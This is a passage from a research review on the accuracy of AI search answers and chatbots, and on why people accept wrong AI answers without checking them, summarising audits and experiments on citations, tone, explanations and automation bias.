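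Evidence on health is mixed. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in health overviews, the highest rate of any topic, but their sample included only 74 of these overviews. They also cite a 2026 audit by Desheng Hu and others of baby care and pregnancy searches, which found inconsistencies between overviews and their sources. Aral and colleagues describe a 2025 audit by Kevin Wu and others of medical answers from several language models with web access. Clinicians validated its results. Even for a top system, about 30% of individual claims had no support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the responses lacked complete support. Those were general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, so the difference from Xu and colleagues' result may reflect the products, their age or the questions. The 94.8% figure does not prove that medical answers are now safe.

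### News and consumer advice

The most widely quoted figure for news answers is that AI assistants get almost half of them wrong. It comes from a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that 45% of answers had a major problem of some kind, 31% had badly flawed sourcing, and 20% got facts wrong.

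The 45% covers more than factual errors. The journalists also graded sourcing, context and whether an answer separated opinion from fact, so an accurate answer with a missing or misleading source could count towards it. The relevant figure for how often the facts were wrong is 20%. Both the headline and DW, a German broadcaster that took part, present the 45% as a measure of accuracy, with DW reporting that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time".

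A newer test found more factual errors. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which covers topics ahead of the US midterm elections, reports that about 30% of responses contained at least one, such as a wrong date, number or policy detail. A single error was enough for even a long answer to count. The company graded the answers with AI judges that agreed with its human experts 86% of the time. The two studies used different questions, products and graders, so the higher figure doesn't show that assistants got worse.

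The British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools on everyday advice, counting AI Overviews and the Gemini chatbot separately. The Independent reports that each tool answered 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights, and experts rated the answers. All six repeatedly made factual errors. One error was a wrong annual limit for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account, which could lead savers to pay in too much. Perplexity scored highest and Meta AI lowest. ChatGPT came second to last, although almost half of the AI users in the organisation's survey used it. Which? still considered the tools very useful for basic research.

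Older tests of news citations gave far worse results. Aral and colleagues report that in 2024 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT Search to identify the sources of 200 quotations, and it was confidently wrong on 146. In the centre's 2025 follow-up, AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time, with Grok at 94%. These tests measured whether a system could trace a passage to its publisher, not whether it could answer a question about the news. The products have also changed so much since then that the results are mainly of historical interest.

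### Repeating known false claims

NewsGuard, which sells data on false claims to AI developers, has run the longest series of tests on whether chatbots repeat such claims. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots spread false claims in 35% of their responses on controversial news topics in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The Decoder reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. NewsGuard blames the rise in false claims on web search, which let chatbots answer questions they used to refuse but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

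The chatbots also corrected more false claims, up from 51% to 65% of responses, assuming every response either repeated the claim, corrected it or declined to answer. Among the questions they answered, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%. So about half of the 17-point increase in the overall share of false responses came from answering more questions, and the rest from doing worse on the ones they answered.

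TechBriefly (2025) explains that the researchers behind the 35% figure tested ten false claims with three styles of prompt, some neutral and some that assumed the claim was true. The test best measures what happens when someone who has already come across a false story asks a chatbot about it, so the 35% does not mean that a third of chatbot news answers are false. With so few claims, one unusually convincing hoax could also change the average noticeably.

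Staff at Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about claims and images they were investigating, and counted 39 major errors in five months. Grok, ChatGPT and two versions of Gemini misidentified an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. The chatbots also made the opposite error. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

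Some errors continued after Full Fact had published the correct information. For example, both versions of Gemini 2.5 still described the Artemis image as real. Google and OpenAI objected that the charity had tested the models through an API, a connection for software developers, which may give different answers from the apps most people use. Full Fact did not give the total number of questions, so its count can't be turned into an error rate. Many of the errors involved identifying pictures and videos, so they may be a poor guide to the accuracy of written answers to written questions.

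Full Fact's other project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, had more favourable results. Staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. The mistakes were less dramatic. Some answers presented out-of-date figures as current, and others described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The questions covered established topics with official pages to draw on, while the 39 errors mostly concerned new rumours and fakes.

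Conspiracy theories show a similar difference between old and new topics. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) describes research by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam of the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group. For a week in January 2026, they collected Google results on "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather, and on "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents. They used both neutral searches and ones a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

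Overviews generally rejected the conspiracy theories, though often by doing little more than calling them "misinformation". Overviews on chemtrails, a theory from the 1990s that Google has been demoting in its results for years, rarely mentioned the conspiracy. But 12.5% of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One described critics' concerns about control as "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". That overview could leave a reader thinking the alleged plot was a reasonable worry, even though a fact-checker might find no false sentence in it. The researchers chose searches likely to cause problems, so the 12.5% figure does not apply to all searches on the topic.

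### Comparisons with ordinary search

An error rate on its own can't show whether AI answers leave people worse informed, since people also find false information through ordinary search results. Most of these tests did not compare AI answers with a non-AI alternative. Oumi did not measure how often people would answer the SimpleQA questions correctly using ordinary search. The EBU and BBC compared assistants, countries and languages, but did not score human-written answers to the same questions. Xu and colleagues did not check how faithfully journalists or encyclopedia editors represent their own sources, so it is unclear whether 11.0% is unusually high.

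In studies that compare AI answers with ordinary search, ordinary search often has problems too. The believer-style searches in the Australian study returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), which reports a test done with NewsGuard, found that chatbots were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A poor result for AI Overviews therefore does not necessarily apply to chatbots, or the reverse.

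Researchers have compared the credibility of sources more often than the truth of answers, and the two largest studies disagree. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. Sources in overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the other links on the same page. On this scale, which combines several expert and public ratings, Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41.

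The scoring methods differ. Aral and colleagues used three credibility categories from Media Bias/Fact Check and merged the middle one with the lowest, so an inconsistent newspaper counted the same as a conspiracy site. A continuous score separates them. But this difference cannot fully explain the results, because Xu and colleagues also used Media Bias/Fact Check's accuracy ratings, and the overviews still scored higher. They found no significant difference with another measure, based on how news sites link to one another.

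The definition of an ordinary result seems to matter more. Xu and colleagues collected about 32 links per page, and half of them led to social media, video or forum sites, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Most of those links were further down the page. The comparison changes if it includes only the links near the top, which people are more likely to notice.

| Ordinary links included | Average credibility of those links | Average credibility of overview sources |
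|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

Someone who usually opens the first link would therefore see slightly more credible sources than those in the overview, while someone who scrolls to the bottom would see much less credible ones. The findings may also disagree because the teams used different queries. Aral and colleagues mostly used stored questions, while Xu and colleagues used trending topics, for which social media posts may take up more of the page. Both findings could be correct for the searches each team ran.

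Better sources would not solve the whole problem. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of an overview's sources and how well those sources supported its claims. In the Oumi test, Google was asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the hall's website, which lists him among its 165 inductees, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

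## Do people accept wrong answers when they meet them?

In most experiments so far, people who get a wrong answer from an AI tool usually accept it, and they feel about as sure of it as they would of a right one. Whether AI search leaves them worse informed overall also depends on how often the tool is wrong and how well they would have done without it.

### Choosing a delivery vehicle

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 90 people in the United States imagined running a delivery service and chose between two SUVs five times. The right choice was the vehicle with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either ordinary Bing links or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5. The experiment is now dated, since GPT-3.5 comes from the first months of AI search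 and the tool cited no sources.

People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per task on average, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using ordinary search. On the first four tasks, where people compared popular models, those using the AI tool chose correctly 95.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for ordinary search.

The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the fifth task because they knew GPT-3.5 often got its cargo space wrong. Participants were told to use the cargo space with the back seats folded down, but the tool tended to give the figure with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look smaller. Only 47% of people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

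It would be natural to read the 47% as the share of people who noticed the mistake, but nobody noticed it. The version published two years later, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, sorts the 51 people with the AI tool by the answer they received. The tool gave 24 of them correct information, and all 24 chose the right vehicle. It gave the other 27 incorrect information, and all 27 chose the wrong one. None of the 27 asked again about the oddly small cargo space, although the tool allowed ten searches per task. (A second experiment tested whether coloured warnings would prompt them to.)

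Among people who asked only once, whether they got the right answer depended on how they phrased the question. Most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer had tended to put it in their own words. The 11 people who broke the problem into four or more searches all got correct answers, though they may have just been used to searching that way.

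Afterwards, both groups rated their tool about equally reliable. The AI users enjoyed the task more, rating the experience 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for ordinary search.

### When the errors outweigh the gains

A rough calculation from these results suggests that people would make better decisions with ordinary search than with AI search if more than about 6% of their questions were like the difficult task. The AI tool raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on the routine tasks and lowered it by 46 on the difficult one. If a share *p* of someone's questions are of the difficult kind, the average change in accuracy is 0.03 × (1 − *p*) − 0.46 × *p*, or 0.03 − 0.49*p*. This reaches zero when *p* is 0.03 divided by 0.49, or about 6%.

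The 6% break-even share is only illustrative, because the 3-point gain on routine tasks was not statistically significant. If the true gain were zero, AI search would do worse overall as soon as any difficult questions came up. If it were six points, the break-even share would be nearly 12%. The calculation also leaves out the 1.8 minutes saved on every task. Many people would accept an occasional mistake about cargo space to save that time, though probably not one about a child's medicine.

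People can also do better with AI search, as they did in a larger experiment that compared ChatGPT with Google. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, reports on 1,503 people in the United States who had to choose the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria. ChatGPT users were faster and more accurate. On the theme-park task, where the information was harder to find, 59% of them chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users. These figures include the effect of any mistakes ChatGPT made.

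Still, 41% of the ChatGPT users chose the wrong theme park. Their final choices can't show whether ChatGPT gave them a wrong answer or they misjudged a right one, so the experiment is better evidence of the overall value of AI search than of over-reliance.

### Questions about videos

A much newer model produced a similar pattern. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) tested 917 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person answered nine questions in three rounds, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round came with three YouTube videos that contained the answers. The videos were under a minute long for some people and up to five minutes for others.

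One group had only the videos. A second group also had an AI assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed the videos. A third group had the same assistant, but in the last round the researchers instructed it to give plausible false answers, which it did more than 90% of the time. Participants with the assistant could use it, the videos or both.

Møller and colleagues had people answer questions about videos, some with an assistant that gave false answers and some with no assistant. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, those with the false assistant got about 20% of the questions right, compared with about half for those without an assistant. People with the false assistant skipped the relevant part for 45% of answers about short videos and 60% of answers about long ones. Up to 51.3% of participants with long videos accepted the assistant's output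 without checking it against the video.

People rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 on average, whether they had no assistant, a helpful one or one that gave false answers. They were slightly less confident when they had not watched the relevant part, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy.

The false assistant did much less harm to the accuracy of people who watched the relevant part, who scored only 5 to 9 points lower than people with no assistant. However, participants chose for themselves whether to watch. Without an assistant, three-quarters of answers came after someone had watched the relevant part, so those who skipped it were a minority who may have been less careful to begin with, whereas skipping was normal with an assistant. Part of the gap between watchers and skippers may therefore come from differences between the people in each group.

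A minority did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 7.9% of their answers when the assistant was helpful, and for 15.7% when it gave false answers. The share rose less with long videos, from 9.9% to 13.8%, perhaps because checking took longer. People with short videos also lost the time the assistant had saved them in earlier rounds.

The false answers came after two rounds of good ones, and Møller and colleagues stress that their results reflect the trust built up in those rounds. This setup is closer to ordinary search, where most answers are right, than to the first use of a tool that is always wrong.

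### What people do with a wrong answer

Researchers can't tell from final answers alone whether someone considered a false statement and believed it or never read it properly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people recruited from two universities clicked, scrolled, typed and pasted while working with a version of GPT-4 that gave planted errors.

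The participants had three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- In a survival quiz, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness to someone stranded on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a bad ranking and defended it, for example by calling matches crucial on the moon, where they can't burn.
- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's summary contained 11 small changes, such as replacing the particles that a sneeze flushes out with cells.
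- They planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which the chatbot supplied 20 false details, including wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city.

People scored worse on the quiz with the chatbot than without it. The quiz needed no outside information, so they could have used common sense to reject some of the chatbot's ranking. The researchers scored each of the three tasks differently, so they do not give an overall acceptance rate. Instead, they looked for habits that went with keeping more of the planted errors.

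In the trip-planning task, people who kept more errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking a whole paragraph and leaving it unedited. Those who kept fewer errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes corrected the text afterwards. They also tended to read the task carefully before asking the chatbot anything. One said they already had "a rough outline" in mind.

Doubting the chatbot did not always protect people from its errors. In the quiz, nine people who relied heavily on it paused for a long time, then typed and retyped a follow-up question, such as one pointing out that the moon has no air, but still ended up with the chatbot's ranking. One heavy user reported arguing with it until "it convinced me". These people had noticed a problem, but they took it back to the same chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to defend its errors.

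The evidence on these habits is only correlational, and some of them may come from the study's set-up. The researchers made the tasks hard enough that people would need the chatbot to finish in time, and warned that they might cut the pay of anyone who didn't take the work seriously. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph with two minutes left may do so because they are short of time, not because they trust the text.

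### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

People may go along with a wrong answer that they would have reached anyway, so an experiment needs a group that works without the AI to show the AI's effect. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included such a group in three experiments with 1,372 people. They adapted a test made of puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents as the ball's price, but the correct answer is five cents.

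Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people answered questions and could consult a chatbot. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. Participants followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Consulting it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them.

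People's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with the chatbot than without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The fall is much smaller than you might expect from the 79.8%, because people didn't always ask the chatbot and would have got some puzzles wrong on their own. By the same calculation as before, the chatbot would have to be wrong on more than 60% of these puzzles before people did worse with it than without it. The threshold for the SUVs was 6% because people using ordinary search already got the right answer over nine times in ten, so they had more to lose from a wrong AI answer.

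In these experiments, people without a chatbot had to rely on their own reasoning, but outside a test they could also decide that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) offered participants that option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, and chose questions on which the AI advice was wrong. The table gives their results as reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

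| Condition | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 44% |
| Wrong AI advice available | 9% | 3% |
| Wrong AI advice, with rewards for accuracy | 16% | 8% |

With AI advice, people answered almost every question and gave a wrong answer about 88% of the time. Without it, they gave a wrong answer 29% of the time if the 27% in the table is a share of all questions, or 41% if it is a share of only the questions they answered. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know, but some would have answered correctly on their own. People's confidence also nearly doubled with the advice.

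The effect was the same whether people asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen. This matters for Google's AI Overviews, which appear without anyone asking for them. A searcher who would have looked at a few confusing links and given up may now leave with a definite answer.

### Summaries that favour one side

Many searches have no single right answer, and an AI summary can influence people on these without containing an error. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone given the same topic saw the same 12 results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most people also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results, at the top of the page or in the middle.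 The researchers had told the model to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

People who saw a summary about benefits had attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who saw one about harms had attitudes 0.27 standard deviations less favourable. Each shift was about 0.4 points on the six-point scale, which is small for any one person. The average person who saw the benefits summary had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of those who saw no summary.

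The summaries influenced people by selecting and emphasising one side, even though the other side was on the same page. They added no information, because everything in them also appeared in the results that the comparison group saw. People did not spend longer on pages with a summary, so extra reading time does not explain the effect.

The summaries had weaker effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries about harms shifted both by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Summaries about benefits had no statistically significant effect on either compared with no summary. Someone who reads about the benefits of raw milk may come to think slightly better of it without planning to drink any.

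Placing the summary at the top moved attitudes slightly further than placing it in the middle, by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms. Only the difference for harms was statistically significant by itself. Placement did not significantly affect intentions or policy support. Moving AI summaries further down the page would therefore probably reduce their influence only a little.

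Real overviews are usually less one-sided than these, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of a typical summary. Participants also saw a static page about a topic they had not chosen, with made-up website names and links they could not open. In an ordinary search, someone might skip the summary for a source they know, or rely on it more because they urgently want an answer.

### Would people be more careful outside the laboratory?

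Little depends on the answers in these experiments. Someone who picks the wrong imaginary SUV loses nothing, so not checking may be reasonable. Two of the research teams tested this by paying people to be accurate. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that this group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Rewards also helped in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, but people using AI remained far less accurate than those without it.

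Small payments therefore make people more careful, but most of the problem remains. A 20-cent bonus is a poor stand-in for the stakes of a decision about a mortgage or a sick child. Higher stakes might make people check more, but they can also come with worry and little time, and no experiment here tested that combination.

The researchers also chose errors that were plausible enough to fool someone, so the acceptance rates may not apply to obvious mistakes or to subjects the reader knows well. The rates also don't measure how often people are misinformed in daily life, because that depends on how often errors occur as well. If 9% of answers were wrong, as in the test of AI Overviews on difficult factual questions, and people accepted 80% of those, about seven answers in 100 would leave someone believing something false. The two percentages come from very different tasks, so this is only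 a rough guide.

People may be more likely to accept a wrong answer when errors are rare. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with an AI assistant that argued for a predetermined answer. In one experiment, some people had four conversations in which the assistant was right, and learned after each one that it was right. When it then argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of the 24 people in that position. They had felt unsure about the question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, but the effect is still very large. A more accurate search engine will mislead people less often, but people may be more likely to believe the errors that remain.

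In the same series of experiments, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 21% of the time if they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they did not. Without that feedback, an assistant that was always right was no more persuasive, at 38%. Even with feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 61% of the time on the questions they felt least sure about. These assistants were instructed to be persuasive, and a search summary doesn't respond to objections. But search users are probably closer to the group without feedback, because they mostly look up things they don't know and may never find out that an answer was wrong.

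The experiments with SUVs, videos and mock results pages each took all their measurements in a single session, so they don't show how long a false belief lasts. A person may forget a false answer by the next day or come across a correction, but for some decisions that would be too late. The dog owner who reads that a weedkiller is safe once dry, for example, may let her dog out before either happens.

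## Why do people trust answers they have not checked?

People who don't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks and by what they already think of the tool. In the largest experiment on these judgements, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), people trusted a text slightly less if they believed AI had written it. Adding links to the AI version raised their trust, and it made no difference whether all the links were valid.

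### One text in several forms

In spring 2024, 4,927 US adults each read nine answers written by Google's AI, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Li and Aral randomly divided them into six groups. One group saw the plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet, Google's older answer format, and was told that AI had not written it. A third saw the AI version with clickable links. The other groups saw versions with further features, such as colours that mark uncertain passages.

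After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend interested in the question.

| Change in presentation | Trust (points out of 7) | Willingness to share (points out of 7) |
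|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result instead of AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links instead of without | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One faulty link instead of all valid links | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

These effects are small. Trust would rise by 0.09 if nine people in 100 raised all five of their ratings by one point and the other 91 changed nothing.

People were less willing to share a text with an AI label, but they may have trusted it just as much. The label's effect on trust was statistically significant in the main analysis, but that analysis did not account for each person giving nine ratings. Li and Aral also ran a stricter check, in which they randomly reshuffled people among the groups 500 times. Differences at least as large as the label's effect on trust appeared in 27% of the reshuffles. The label's effect on sharing and both effects of links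 remained statistically significant in this check.

The result for faulty links is narrow. Li and Aral altered only one link per answer, replacing it with a broken link for five questions and a link to an irrelevant page for two. A reader would usually have had to open that link to notice.

The other two questions had no altered version because Google's own answers were already flawed. When asked how government policy could fight inflation, Google recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Adding the links still significantly raised trust in this answer. This result is more worrying than the one for altered links because both the advice and its source were wrong.

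Links raised trust most among people without a college degree, people who worked outside technology, and Democrats. Graduates, technology workers and Republicans already trusted AI answers more, so links may have had less room to raise their trust. Li and Aral also conclude that people with little experience of AI are more easily swayed by links, but their results show no significant difference by how often people used AI.

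### Why links reassure people

A link may reassure people simply because they could check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* by having 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate each answer from 1 to 10. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

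Some participants saw answers with citations that the researchers had picked at random from other people's questions. They trusted these answers less than answers with valid citations, whereas Li and Aral found no penalty for faulty links. The random citations were probably easier to recognize as bad, because every one was irrelevant and readers could see its web address by hovering over it.

Good sources can also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. The answers included a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers measured reliance, not just trust, by recording whether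 people submitted the AI's answer as their own.

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points and slightly raised acceptance of right ones.

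These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of the time for those who had sources but opened none. Even so, people who received a wrong answer with sources were more confident on average than people who received one without sources. Several participants took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility, and one called their absence "a red flag".

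Readers learn from an AI label only what kind of author wrote the text, while links make it look as if this particular answer has evidence behind it. Links reassure readers who never open them, though readers who do open them may find reasons to doubt the answer.

### Clear writing and long explanations

Language models usually write well even when they are wrong, so readers don't get the reason for doubt that a badly written web page gives them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, points out that right and wrong answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Readers who treat good writing as a sign of accuracy will therefore be misled.

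Some evidence suggests that people trust answers they have not checked. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one drawing on a good range of relevant web passages and the other on a narrow set or on the model's memory. The workers trusted the better-sourced answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons, though some of the rest were ties. They often said the other answer was clearer or gave more practical advice.

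The study had only 21 participants, and six of them made 60% of the comparisons. An answer from a model's memory can be true and more useful, so preferring it isn't always a mistake. The study did not vary ease of reading by itself, so ease of reading is a plausible cause that has not been properly tested.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to an AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. It also made them feel they had heard enough. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people said they would ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after seeing the answer with an explanation.

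Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which was a clue that the answer was wrong. For example, the AI's answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million of the continent's 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations, so some people were evidently reading closely. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

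Longer explanations also make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users normally do not see.

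When one answer was right and another was wrong, the models assigned higher confidence to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' usual explanations did so about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. The models in this study are old, but there is no obvious reason for people to read newer models' explanations differently.

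Kim and colleagues think chatbots probably include explanations by default because of how they are trained. Developers adjust models partly to produce answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer ones.

### A friendly tone

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a warm tone makes people more trusting. They asked 199 people six hard questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each person three right and three wrong answers. For half of the participants, it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. Everyone could search the web or consult another chatbot.

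The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that someone would accept a wrong answer. For a person who otherwise had a 50% chance of accepting it, the chance rose to about 67%. The tone did not change how often people checked.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect of warmth was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance, so warmth may simply make people more agreeable. With all the answers combined, the effect was smaller and not significant. Blanchard and colleagues also list a 2025 experiment by Pak and others that, according to its title, found that politeness made people less susceptible to AI errors. Politeness differs from warmth, but the evidence against friendly chatbots is far from conclusive.

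People's trust in AI answers may depend on what they have heard about AI, as well as on how it speaks to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In a follow-up experiment with 604 people, those who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Thinking of a chatbot as a machine may help people stay alert to its mistakes.

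### A name people know

People may also trust an answer because of the organisation behind it. A patient who uses a hospital's chatbot can reasonably assume that the hospital has approved its answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that marketing a tool as reliable or already vetted strengthens this assumption, even if the same organisation also posts a disclaimer.

The provider's reputation is the least tested of the proposed causes. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of chatbots that organisations provide, and Li and Aral could not measure the effect of Google's name because they introduced every group to the same Google product. One of their groups read a description, adapted from Google's own, that stressed "high-quality web results" but also listed some limitations. The description had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used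 generative AI. Reassurance from a company may matter most to people who have no experience with the technology.

### A record of right answers

Most users have some experience with AI answers, and most of the answers they have seen were probably right. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a small study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, reports that 11 participants came to trust it more after confirming some of its information. One noticed that an answer closely matched what a doctor had told them. Experiments with assistants that start out accurate and then give false answers suggest that people extend this trust to answers they have not checked.

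It is sensible to trust a source that has usually been right, but people see only part of its record. If a search tool gives someone nine wrong answers in 100 and the person discovers three of them, the tool will seem to be right 97% of the time when the true figure is 91%. The record may also come from easier questions, and a tool that is reliable on football scores and recipes may not be reliable on weedkillers.

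Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before chatbots existed. They call it automation bias, a tendency to follow an automated system instead of looking for other evidence. Someone may act on a wrong instruction, or miss a danger because the system gave no warning. In search, a dog owner may believe an AI overview that wrongly says a weedkiller is safe for dogs, or may not think to ask if the overview never mentions them.

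### The cost of checking

Checking takes time and often fails. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people given sources spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened one and 1.1 minutes when they did not. If 9% of answers were wrong, as in the test of Google's overviews on difficult questions, someone who spent an extra minute checking each of 100 answers would find at most nine errors, or about one every 11 minutes.

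The real benefit of checking is probably smaller. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right only 13 percentage points more often than those who did not. At that rate, 100 minutes of checking would correct about one error. This is a rough estimate, because the questions were unusually hard and the people who opened sources may have differed from those who did not. Few people would spend that long to avoid one trivial mistake, but an extra minute is a small effort when an answer matters.

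It therefore makes sense to check selectively, but people don't seem to choose well which answers to check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Many did the same thing on all six questions, with 82 of the 199 opening ordinary websites every time and 63 never opening any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these sites. One participant, who used ChatGPT throughout the day, admitted to trusting it "blindly".

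Visiting a greater number of ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy either. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, so a quick search could easily confirm the chatbot's mistake. Every question also carried the same small reward, so the experiment cannot show whether people check more when more depends on the answer.

### What surveys of trust can miss

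People often express more doubt in surveys than they show in experiments. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, fewer than half of the people who used chatbots for news said they trusted the answers they got, but people in experiments usually accept wrong answers.

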